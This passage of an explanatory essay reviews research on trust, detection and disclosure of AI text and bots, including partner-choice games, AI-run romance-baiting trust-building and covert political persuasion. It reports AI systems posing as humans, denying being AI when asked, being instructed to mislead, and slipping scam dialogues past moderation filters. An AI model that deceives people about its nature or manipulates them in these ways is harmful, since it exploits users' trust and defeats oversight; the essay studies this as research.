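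The experiment had so few students that it could have missed a modest effect on interviews. The students also used GPT-3.5, which was weaker than the best models of the time and is far weaker than today's. The result shows that a letter can give recruiters something a weak model does not supply, but a better model might.

In a second experiment, 401 other recruiters each graded five of the letters. Some had to guess which letters ChatGPT had helped to write, and they were right 49% of the time. Others were told. The informed recruiters graded the AI-assisted letters about the same as the guessers did, but they gave higher grades to the unaided letters and were more willing to interview the people who wrote them. The difference was clearest for the best letters.

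The recruiters believed that 61% of applicants use language models, so they learned little from being told that a letter involved AI. They learned more from being told that a good letter did not. But the researchers had vouched for those letters, whereas a real applicant can only claim not to have used AI, and applicants who did use it can claim the same.

### Trust in profiles that might be AI

Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, tested how AI-written profiles affect trust. Americans read profiles of hosts on Airbnb, a site where people rent out their homes, and rated each host's trustworthiness from 0 to 100. Humans had written every profile, and the researchers varied only what readers believed about who wrote them.

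In the first experiment, one group thought that AI had written all ten profiles and another thought that the hosts had. Both groups gave an average rating of 66.6. In the second, readers were told that AI had written some of the profiles, and the more they suspected that a profile was written by AI, the less they trusted the host. This may be because they were quicker to suspect AI when they already disliked a host.

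The third experiment dealt with this problem by using profiles that other people had judged to be AI-like or human-like. The AI-like profiles did slightly better when readers believed that hosts had written all the profiles, but lost three to five points relative to the human-like ones when readers believed that AI had written some of them. The loss was smallest without labels and largest when readers had to judge who wrote each profile before rating the host.

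Suspected AI text therefore lowered trust only where readers thought some of the text was human. Similarly, the avatars in the video experiment lost the most trust when they appeared beside real faces. The first experiment doesn't quite show that the distrust will fade once everyone uses AI. People tend to rate things against the alternatives in front of them, and readers who saw only "AI" profiles had no others to compare them with. They might still have preferred a site with human profiles. The researchers also didn't test a gradual rise in the share of AI profiles, which is closer to what has happened since.

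Later results are mixed. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) reports that suspecting or knowing that AI was used has also lowered trust in chats, online dating and email. But *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) found no change in how people perceived text messages.

In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), people judged senders to be less warm when their messages were labelled as AI-assisted, even though the label left no doubt about AI's involvement. The researchers suggest that thanks or an apology in someone's own words seems to show a feeling strong enough to prompt those words. When AI has helped write an apology, a reader can't tell whether the sender feels sorry or merely knows that an apology is due. The researchers expect people to write ever warmer messages to make the same impression, which would make warm wording even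 less informative.

### Telling AI from human

Readers who want to discount AI text first have to recognise it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether self-descriptions were written by AI and were right 50–52% of the time. Training has raised accuracy only to about 55%. In *TURING*, by Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 214 people judged 500 texts in ten genres and were right about 59% of the time.

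Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026. Of 24 estimates of how well people detect AI-written text, only two were clearly above chance. People did better with voices, scoring above chance in all three studies.

This count understates how well readers do. Ramos based the margin of error on the number of judges, so a study with very few judges could not qualify however well its judges did. Two people who assessed applicants to a physical therapy course identified AI-written personal statements 97% and 99% of the time, yet their study is not one of the two. But most professionals did much worse, such as members of a medical school's admissions committee, who were right 56% of the time.

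Practice with AI seems to help people recognise AI-written text more than training does. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that people who use language models every day for writing can identify AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy and point to the wording that revealed it. If so, some readers will get better at recognising AI text as it becomes common.

Warnings have less consistent effects. In one small study in Ramos's review, women who knew their chat partner might be a machine were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not know. But *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a warning about AI authorship reduced trust in texts without making readers significantly better at spotting the AI ones. The results may differ because a suspicious person can question a chat partner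 but not a finished text.

Questioning does not always help either. In a three-party Turing test, a judge chats with a person and an AI system and decides which is the person. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a persona, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Without the persona, the model did far worse. In an earlier test with one partner at a time, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025), judges thought GPT-4 was human in 54% of conversations and real people were human in only 67%. Much stronger models have since replaced both systems.

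The cues people use help explain these mistakes. Jakesch and colleagues' readers took a chatty style and personal details as signs of a human, and lists of irrelevant facts as signs of AI. Other readers have relied on wordiness and grammatical errors. In the three-party test, according to Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time*, the models convinced judges with directness and relatable mistakes, not with displays of knowledge. Anyone can instruct a model to produce all of these cues.

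### Many users, few cheats

Even perfect detection of AI text would be a poor way to find cheats. Suppose five applicants in every 100 invent part of their experience, and all five use AI to write their letters. An employer who rejects every AI-written letter will catch all five, but will also reject every honest applicant who used AI.

| Applicants who use AI | Rejected for using AI | Share of those rejected who were lying |
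|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 10 | 50% |
| 60 in 100 | 60 | 8% |
| 90 in 100 | 90 | 6% |

The number of liars is the same in every row. Being suspicious of AI text was a rough but usable rule while few honest people used AI, and it fails because honest people started using it. Unlike a cuckoo's egg, which always harms the host, AI text can come from an honest person.

Employers can go back to checking applicants in other ways, but those checks take the employer's time, whereas writing a letter took the applicant's. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* suggests live conversations and tests, at least for more valuable jobs. The average job on Freelancer.com drew 63 applications, up from 29 before ChatGPT. Employers in the later period seriously considered about 17 applications per job. A 20-minute call with each of those 17 applicants would take nearly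 six hours, to fill a job that pays about $108.

Having AI read applications is cheaper, but it may reward candidates for using AI rather than for their quality. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the students' letters, it gave higher marks to the ones it had helped to write. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found a similar preference, which did not depend on the candidate's quality.

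Rejection does little to drive out poor or dishonest applicants, because a failed application now wastes even less of their time. Freelancer.com limits monthly applications. When the AI tool arrived, free members could send six and members on the $8.95 plan could send 100. Like a fee, a limit makes applicants choose the jobs they want most, but it does not show which applicants can do those jobs.

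Bad work has more lasting consequences, provided the rating stays with the worker. Employers therefore have good reason to rely on past reviews, which an applicant can't get from a chatbot by asking for a better letter (although reviews can be faked in other ways). But in Galdin and Silbert's later sample, 84% of the workers who applied had never had a job on the site. A skilled newcomer who could once stand out by spending two minutes on a careful proposal now looks much like an unskilled newcomer, or like a cheat who has opened a new account.

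Galdin suggests that an employer could hire someone for the first tenth of a job as a trial. A newcomer could then show skill by doing the work, which is harder to fake than a cover letter if the employer can judge the result. The employer would have to pay for that tenth, though, and would lose some time whenever the trial failed.

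## Choosing partners in groups of people and bots

A client choosing between two unknown freelancers can at first judge them only by their messages, but can learn from how each job turns out. If some of the freelancers are AI systems, the client might also learn which kind of partner is more reliable. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues tested this with 675 people in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (2025).

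### How the game works

In each round, a player called the selector receives 10 points and meets two candidates. The selector can send both the same question, such as how many points they would give back, and all three players can read the replies. The selector then either keeps the 10 points or invests them in one candidate. An investment triples to 30 points, and the chosen candidate decides how many to return, so the selector gains by investing only if the candidate returns more than 10. Both candidates commit to a number before they know whom the selector has chosen, and all three players see both numbers at the end of the round.

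Each group had five selectors and ten candidates. In the mixed groups, five candidates were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. The researchers gave each bot the rules and an invented personality but no advice on strategy, and the bots did not learn from earlier rounds. Partners changed every round and stayed anonymous, so selectors could learn about candidates in general but could not remember a particular cheater or warn each other about one.

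### Credit for the wrong candidates

In the first study, the researchers did not tell anyone about the bots. The bots returned 19.1 points on average and the people in the same groups returned 11.4. Bots also kept their promises, whereas people often broke theirs. The bots' replies averaged 120 characters, compared with 48 for people, so a selector who always picked the longer reply would have chosen a bot in 95% of the rounds that offered one.

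When real selectors invested, they chose a person 53% of the time, so they did not favour the bots. In 43% of rounds, another option would have earned them more, compared with 32% in all-human groups. Part of this gap may arise because a bot and a person seldom return the same amount. If two people would both return 15 points, the selector can't choose wrongly between them. Selectors in mixed groups still earned more overall than those in all-human groups, because they picked a generous bot fairly often.

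Their expectations were further from the truth, though.

| Mixed groups, first study | Points returned | Points selectors expected |
|---|---|---|
| Bots, all rounds | 19.1 | 13.7 |
| People, all rounds | 11.4 | 12.8 |
| People, first round | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| People, last round | 9.7 | 13.7 |

In groups of people and bots, selectors' estimates of what people would return were reasonably accurate at first but became less accurate with experience. By the last round, selectors expected nearly 14 points from people who were returning slightly less than the 10 points invested. In all-human groups, expectations stayed close to what candidates returned.

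Jiang and colleagues conclude that selectors gave people credit for the bots' generosity. Their learning model, fitted to the selectors' expectations, suggests that selectors expected less of bots after a disappointing return from a person, and more of people after a better-than-expected return from a bot. The less generous people therefore benefited from being hard to tell from bots.

A lack of suspicion does not explain the selectors' failure. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), a longer version of the paper, reports that 83% of participants in mixed groups thought by the end that at least one player was a bot, but so did 55% of those in all-human groups.

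### What labels corrected

In the second study, the researchers told all 300 participants that some candidates might be bots. Half the groups also saw an icon marking each candidate as a human or a bot. Selectors who saw the icons avoided bots at first and later preferred them.

| Groups with labels | Chose a bot | Chose a person | Kept the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two rounds | 36% | 53% | 11% |
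| Second half of the game | 54% | 39% | 7% |

Selectors seem to have preferred dealing with a person until the difference in returns became too large to ignore. Lower expectations of the bots do not explain this preference. Even in the first two rounds, selectors expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.1 from people, although this difference was not statistically significant.

Labels corrected much of the selectors' underestimate of how many points bots would give. By the final round, selectors expected 18.2 points from bots, only about two fewer than bots gave. Selectors lost an average of 2.7 points a round to poor choices with labels and 3.9 without them.

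It is less clear whether labels corrected the overestimate of people. In the shorter paper, Jiang and colleagues found no significant reduction in this error. In the longer one, they report that selectors significantly overestimated people without labels but not with them. Both findings can be true of the same data, because an error can stop being statistically significant without the decrease itself being significant.

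The longer paper adds a third study, in which 300 more people played 18 rounds instead of ten. Labels again made selectors less likely to choose bots at first and more likely to choose them later, and this time labels reduced both errors. But selectors without labels also came to choose bots more often than people, by 50% to 41% in the second half. Some of them, especially those with the least accurate expectations, stopped investing in anyone. People can therefore partly learn without labels if they play long enough and see every result, but some may give up on honest partners first.

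Competition from generous bots did not make people more generous. In the second study, human candidates in the labelled groups were chosen less often and responded by returning less. This kept their earnings steady, but over 18 rounds their earnings fell. Jiang and colleagues suggest that individuals had little reason to improve a reputation that all the human candidates shared.

A model by Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, suggests that strict AI partners would have more influence than generous ones. In the model, one player offers another either half or a tenth of a sum, and both get nothing if the second player refuses. AI agents that always refused unfair offers spread fairness among the simulated humans far better than AI agents that always made fair ones. Someone who offers a tenth keeps nine-tenths if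 the other player accepts, so the fair offer earns more only when over four in nine players refuse the unfair one. A generous AI doesn't make unfair offers less profitable. The bots in the partner-selection game were also generous, and they could not refuse anybody.

Jiang and colleagues gave five other leading models the same instructions as GPT-4o, and four of them also returned more than people did. They did not test how human selectors would respond to those models. A deployer could also instruct any of them to return less.

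### Whether labels change how people treat a partner

Other experiments suggest that disclosing AI lowers trust at first. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people and organisations that disclosed their use of AI were trusted less. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) reports on research in which people showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew an AI was deciding for their partner, but behaved as usual when they were unsure.

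*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar coolness towards bots outside the laboratory. The researchers gave small awards to users of the discussion site Reddit, some from an account that looked human and some from one openly identified as a bot. Users were more likely to reply to the account that looked human.

These results give deployers a reason to hide their bots. In the partner-selection game, selectors came to favour labelled bots after several rounds, but a business that deals with each customer once may never have enough interactions for that to happen.

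When people see only what a whole group does, it may not matter whether a bot in the group is labelled as a human or an AI. For *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (2026), Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut had 236 people play in groups of three humans and one bot. They presented the bot as a human to some groups and as an AI to others. In each of ten rounds, each player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally. Players saw only the total.

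Calling the bot an AI changed people's average contribution by less than half a token, and the study was precise enough to rule out a difference of five tokens. People gave more when the others had given more in the previous round, but whether the bot gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's average made no significant difference. A bot that took its share of every fund and never contributed therefore did no detectable damage to cooperation, probably because nobody could see which player was giving nothing.

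That result may depend on bots being a minority. Mutzner and colleagues cite research by Makovi and others in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines.

### Exploiting a cooperative machine

People can also cheat bots. In 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported that Americans were more willing to exploit a cooperative AI than a cooperative person. In one of their games, the first player could stop, which gave both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player could then give both of them 70 points or take 100 and leave the first player nothing. Participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human, so they weren't simply protecting themselves against it.

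The result does not hold everywhere. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025) repeated the games with 600 people in Japan, who cooperated with AI as much as with humans. Americans felt bad about exploiting a person but not a machine, whereas the Japanese participants felt much the same about both. Bazazi et al. (*AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, 2025) had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI. According to Mutzner and colleagues, cooperation did not differ significantly between the two labels.

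Karpus and colleagues were interested in machines that work for somebody else, because exploiting such a machine can harm the person it works for. For example, a cyclist delays a driverless car's passenger by cutting in front of the car, knowing it will always brake. In the earlier example based on Frank's model, many obliging AI partners let human cheats multiply. If people feel no guilt about cheating a machine, some who are honest with other people might cheat AI partners too.

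A little evidence suggests that such habits don't carry over to dealings with people. After the common-fund game, Mutzner and colleagues had participants play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with a member of their group. Those whose groups had included a labelled AI were no less cooperative, but they had only shared a group with the AI and had no chance to exploit it directly.

### Whether honest AIs would protect dishonest ones

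In the partner-selection game, AI counterparts were common and more honest than the people, so a selector who avoided AI as a precaution would have ended up with worse partners. But all the bots ran on the same model with similar instructions, so the game did not show what happens when a few AI counterparts cheat and the rest are honest.

If selectors can see that a candidate is a bot but not which bot it is, the sensible policy is to judge every bot by the average. In the labelled groups of the second study, bots returned an average of 19.2 points and people 12.2. If 10% of the bots returned nothing and the rest stayed the same, the average return from a bot would be 17.3 points. If 30% returned nothing, it would be 13.4, still more than the average person returned. Selectors should switch to people only when more than about 36% of bots cheat. Below that level, they have no reason to choose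 a cheating bot less often than an honest one, and a cheating bot keeps 30 points each time it is chosen, while an honest one keeps about 11.

This calculation shows what sensible selectors would do, and parts of it have experimental support. Selectors in the labelled groups came to trust bots as a category because they could not tell one bot from another. An AI's good record can also make its later falsehoods more persuasive. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues where people followed a previously accurate chatbot 67% of the time, its last answer was always wrong, and it argued against a correct answer that people were 95% sure of on average. However, that chatbot had earned people's trust itself, whereas a dishonest newcomer would rely on trust that other systems had earned.

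People may also be slow to react when an AI cheats. In *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (2025), Tan, Li and Wu had adults play a repeated investment game with partners described as human or AI. People trusted both equally at the start, but they invested more with the AI as the game went on. They were also more willing to invest again after the AI failed to repay them.

One reason could be that people mistake an AI's cheating for a malfunction. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues told a chatbot to mislead participants. After it gave four wrong answers, participants thought honest error was about as likely as deliberate deception. The card-selection experiments suggest that people look much less carefully for violations that seem accidental.

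Other evidence suggests that the protection could disappear quickly once someone exposes a cheat. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) asked people to read about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. Readers thought worse of AIs in general when the assistant was an AI, but not of humans when it was a human with the same name. These were judgements about a story, with no money at stake, but they suggest that one exposed cheat could make people trust many honest systems somewhat less.

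The two findings are compatible because Tan's participants saw an AI fail to repay them without learning why, while Manoli's readers knew that the harm was intentional. A dishonest minority of AIs would therefore be safest if its victims never found out or blamed a software fault. None of these experiments mixed honest and dishonest AI counterparts under the same label, so it is still an inference that the honest ones would protect the others.

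A dishonest AI may not need that protection. Jones and colleagues compared chatbots with human advisers. In conversations where the chatbot was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, people accepted its answer in 74% of first disagreements, before it had any record. After four good answers, the figure rose to 90%, though the evidence for this increase is weak. People seem readier to accept an unfamiliar AI's answer to a physics puzzle than to trust it with their money.

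### Duties to disclose bots

Labels can help only if bots carry them. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide AI systems for direct contact with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Under the Act's original timetable, this duty was to apply from 2 August 2026. California has had a narrower law since 2019, which bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

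It is hard to say when people can tell that they are talking to an AI. In the comparison by Jones and colleagues, 94% of people who had talked to an unlabelled chatbot correctly said it was an AI. But 53% of those who had talked to a human also said they had talked to an AI, so a correct guess does not show that the person could tell the difference.

Disclosure laws also depend on deployers obeying them, and deployers who plan to deceive people have the most reason not to. If nearly all honest bots carried a label, people might become more confident that an unlabelled partner was human. An unlabelled dishonest bot could then benefit from any extra trust people give humans, at least until someone traced it to its deployer.

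Even an accurate label shows only whether a partner is a person or a bot. This was useful in the partner-selection game because all the bots were generous. But a customer could not use the same label to identify which shopping assistants earn a hidden commission.

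## Undisclosed AI in long conversations

Someone who uses a bot to deceive people has little reason to label it as one, and can keep it talking to the same person for weeks. Romance-baiting scams depend on conversations of that length. In these scams, a stranger starts a friendship or romance online and, once the victim trusts them, steers the victim into a fake investment.

### Who does the talking

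In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied how much of this work AI could take over. They interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around such operations in South-East Asia, as well as five victims. Most of the 115 low-level workers among them were survivors of human trafficking.

The low-level workers make the first contact and then spend weeks or months winning a target's trust by text message. When they succeed, they hand the target to senior staff, who get the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on contact and trust-building. The other 13% ran the operation, took victims' money and laundered it. (Other operations may divide the work differently.)

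Because winning someone's trust takes so much labour, workers drop people who have little money, reply seldom or keep raising doubts.

From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in that period said that workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to translate messages, adjust their tone and draft replies. Nobody reported that AI ran the whole trust-building stage by itself. The main reason was that forced labour was still cheaper than AI.

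### A week with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could do the trust-building. For seven days, 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, texted with two strangers, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. The other was a person from the university who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their job. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

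The volunteers trusted the AI more than the human overall (p = 0.007), and the gap was clearest for emotional trust (p = 0.004). The AI also scored higher on reliability and on a scale of online trust, but those differences could have been due to chance (p = 0.076 and p = 0.085). Ten volunteers (46%) installed the app the AI recommended, and four (18%) installed the one the human recommended. By an exact test for paired choices, that gap is statistically significant only if all four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some volunteers may have preferred the productivity app regardless of who recommended it.

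The volunteers sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI, and one of them called it "a very good listener". The human partners had far less practice than real scammers, who may also face violence if they miss their quotas. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that an AI can win trust over a week than that it would outdo a professional scammer. It also required people to keep talking, so it can't show whether the AI would have held their interest through the first few messages, when many real targets drop out.

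Some volunteers briefly doubted that the AI was human, usually because it seemed to know so much. Gressel and colleagues report that nearly all of them decided it was a person after all, but don't give a number. One volunteer asked the AI whether it was using AI to write its replies, and believed it when it said it was typing between work projects.

Yet when the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one, compared with the 11 or so expected from guessing. The volunteers must have noticed real differences between their partners without asking themselves what those differences meant. This fits Levine's account of the truth-default, in which people have the evidence but nothing prompts them to use it. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight, but hindsight can make people feel that they knew all along without helping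 them choose correctly.

Asking the partner directly whether it was an AI would not have helped. The researchers put five versions of the question, 20 times each, to three leading models instructed to stay in character as a human, and no model admitted to being an AI.

Automatic filters did no better. The researchers generated 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues and ran them through three widely used moderation tools. One tool flagged 98% of a set of tax-scam dialogues, but none correctly identified a single romance-baiting dialogue. The tax scams contained threats, whereas the romance-baiting messages were friendly, so a filter for offensive or criminal content had nothing to flag. People who look for broken agreements have the same difficulty at this stage, because nobody has broken one yet.

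### What the fraud figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints about internet crime, includes separate figures for AI. The FBI had not done this before, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

| Reported in 2025 | Complaints | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.6 billion |
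| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | $929 million |
| Related to AI, across all types | 22,364 | $893 million |

About 2% of the complaints and 4% of the losses involved AI. The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average. According to iTnews, $632 million of the investment losses involved AI. Romance baiting combines investment and romance fraud, so it could fall under either category.

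These counts include only AI that people noticed or suspected. A victim whose "girlfriend" used ChatGPT to polish her messages would probably never know, and the FBI says the AI figures may be too low. They could also be too high if victims blame AI for what a person did. The figures show that criminals already use AI in costly frauds, but not what share of manipulators use it, let alone what share of AI counterparts manipulate.

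### Open argument and hidden argument

Each volunteer in the seven-day experiment had only one human partner to compare with the AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with far more skilled human persuaders. In 18,978 text conversations, AI systems and human persuaders tried to change the minds of 6,923 people, and nobody told these people which they were talking to.

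Most of the conversations were about British policy and lasted about 14 minutes. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else.

| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
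| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity.

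The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Persuasion helps people when it rests on good evidence, but listeners could hardly tell whether it did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up. False claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

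Among the people Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations.

All of this depends on people sitting through an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to fit its argument into conversations about other things. They built the chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, it argued against some people's views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an ordinary version throughout, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

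| | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words on the subject, per conversation | 54 | 212 |

The one-point change was too small to distinguish from zero.

One reason for the contrast is that the chatbot seldom made the hidden argument. It brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the argument. Adjusting for those people roughly doubles the effect, to 0.068, which is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Forgetting may explain some of the remaining gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately.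 But people who heard the hidden argument more often were no more persuaded than the rest, so a passing remark seems to have only a weak effect even when people hear it.

Hiding the aim therefore limits how much a chatbot can say, because it has to wait for an opening and then keep its comments short. The open persuader could use the whole conversation, and it moved people much further even though they could see that it was trying to persuade them.

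Even in the hidden version, people rated the chatbot slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, which would matter to a company that wants repeat customers. Velez and colleagues say outsiders could catch a company doing this by checking whether its chatbot had begun to answer the same questions differently.

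Neither restraint applies to romance baiting. A scammer doesn't have to wait for an opening, because the friendship is the subject of the conversation and every message can add to it. Outsiders can't test a private chat by sending it the same questions, and the scammer has to defraud each victim only once. Everyone in the basic-income experiment also knew they were talking to a chatbot, and only its purpose was hidden. The small effect of hidden political argument is reassuring about popular assistants, but it is weak evidence about a bot that poses as a friend.

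### Warmth and fluency without the effort

Maynard (2026) argues in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that the main danger may come from qualities AI systems really have, rather than from deceit. A person who speaks fluently about a complicated subject has usually studied it. Someone who listens closely is giving up time, and someone with nothing to sell has less reason to mislead. AI systems are also fluent, attentive and free of personal ambition, but this takes them almost no effort, so these qualities aren't the evidence they would be in a person. Maynard calls them "honest non-signals".

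People already ignore many claims that take little effort to make, such as an advert that calls a product the best in the world. Maynard argues that they do so because they know the claim took little effort and can see what the advertiser wants. An AI's reply, by contrast, fits the question asked and looks as though it took effort. The AI also earns no commission, although the company behind it may. Epistemic vigilance means checking speakers and their claims for reasons to doubt, and here listeners may find none.

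Maynard presents this as an untested hypothesis and leaves deliberate manipulation aside. The experiments above nevertheless bear on parts of it.

The AI's warmth seems to explain much of the result of the seven-day experiment, where volunteers praised it for listening and being positive. But they thought it was a person, so they misread its attention just as they would have misread a human fraudster's. To test Maynard's claim, researchers would need to check whether people respond the same way when they know the attention takes no effort.

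The political conversations fit the hypothesis less well. If fluency were enough to get past people's defences, the AI limited to short, slow messages should have kept some of its lead, but it kept none. Humans who relied on warmth, through stories or sympathetic listening, did no better than those who relied on facts. The strongest predictor of success was the number of checkable claims. That suggests an amended version of Maynard's argument: a person who can produce 37 relevant claims in a quarter of an hour has normally read a lot, so listeners may take the quantity as a sign of knowledge. Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation but could not separate it from others, such as a longer list of arguments being more likely to include one that a particular listener finds convincing.

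Maynard also speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable, partly because they trust their own ability to notice problems. The only related evidence in these experiments suggests the opposite, since the AI's lead over humans was smaller with people who knew a good deal about the issue (5.4 points) than with people who knew less (7.0 points). However, knowing about an issue isn't the same as being sophisticated in general.

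People can also reject fluent nonsense. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* reports an experiment in which 99 Polish students each read one of three conversations about exercise and mental health, all written by GPT-4 in the same polished style. They rated the accurate one 5.3 out of 7 for credibility, and the two pseudoscientific ones 3.7 and 3.4. Students who more readily admitted that their own views on health might be wrong rated the pseudoscience as less credible than other students did, but not the accurate advice, although groups of 33 are too small to be sure of that difference. These students were no better than the others at recognising AI as the source. People can therefore judge a text's claims without knowing who wrote it, at least when the text includes a claim as implausible as one used here, that contracting muscles produce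 electromagnetic fields that realign the nerves.

### Learning to discount it, as with advertising

Maynard concedes that much of people's vigilance is learned. People became sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century, and they might learn to discount an AI's warmth in the same way. Maynard expects the problem to shrink where people get clear feedback about an AI's mistakes, know the subject well or compare its answers with other sources. The experiment in which people stopped following a chatbot after seeing it make four mistakes supports the point about feedback. Velez and colleagues cite recent work by Reed Orchinik and David Rand in which a brief lesson in AI literacy helped protect people against political persuasion by AI.

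The evidence so far is less hopeful than the comparison with advertising, though. Advertising is easy to recognise, and buyers soon learn from a disappointing product. People in the basic-income experiment recognised the open conversation as persuasion and changed their minds anyway. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. People would have to learn to give less weight to a long list of relevant facts, which is a bad habit when the facts are true.

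In romance baiting, the feedback is false. Operators show victims early profits and often let them withdraw some real money, so a cautious victim who begins with a small test sees it succeed. Victims learn that they were cheated only after a large loss, so most people would have to learn from someone else's experience to avoid it.

### When attention was scarce

A stranger who writes to someone every day for two months gives up a lot of time, and few people would do that for someone they didn't care about. Attention was therefore evidence of good faith. The time it took also limited how many people a manipulator could pursue at once.

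Scammers drop unpromising targets, which has protected doubtful people who didn't see through the scam but would have taken more work than the next target. An invented example shows what happens if conversations become cheap for scammers to hold. Suppose 1,000 people answer a first message, of whom 100 are trusting and 900 doubtful. If one in 50 of the trusting people and one in 1,000 of the doubtful people would eventually lose $10,000, a full conversation brings in an average of $200 from a trusting person and $10 from a doubtful one.

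| Cost of a full conversation | People pursued | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| $60, with a human worker | 100 | 2 |
| $2, with an AI | 1,000 | 2.9 |

This is the earlier break-even rule applied to each kind of target. The number of victims rises by less than half, while the number of people in a long conversation with a manipulator rises tenfold. If those 1,000 people also make 300 genuine friends online over the same period, the share of attentive strangers who are manipulators rises from 25% to 77%. Someone who trusts every attentive stranger used to be right 75% of the time and is now right only 23% of the time, even though their judgement is no worse.

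The change in the example happens because manipulative AI is common. Honest AI companions that disclose they are AI would not have the same effect, however many people used them, because users who know they are talking to a machine have no reason to see its attention as a sacrifice.

However, the scarcity of human attention was never a complete defence. Criminal groups had already lowered the cost of attention by forcing trafficked people to talk to victims. The FBI counted $7.2 billion in losses to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025 and says that gangs using forced labour run most of them. If AI becomes cheaper than forced labour, it will lower that cost further.

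The experiments don't show whether people judge manipulators less accurately when manipulators are more common, because none varied how common they were. Widespread news of hidden bots might help people detect them, since the volunteers easily identified the AI once they were told to look for one. But the volunteers could compare the AI with a human partner, and they knew that exactly one of the two was an AI. A wary person with a single new friend has neither advantage and could easily accuse a human of being an AI.

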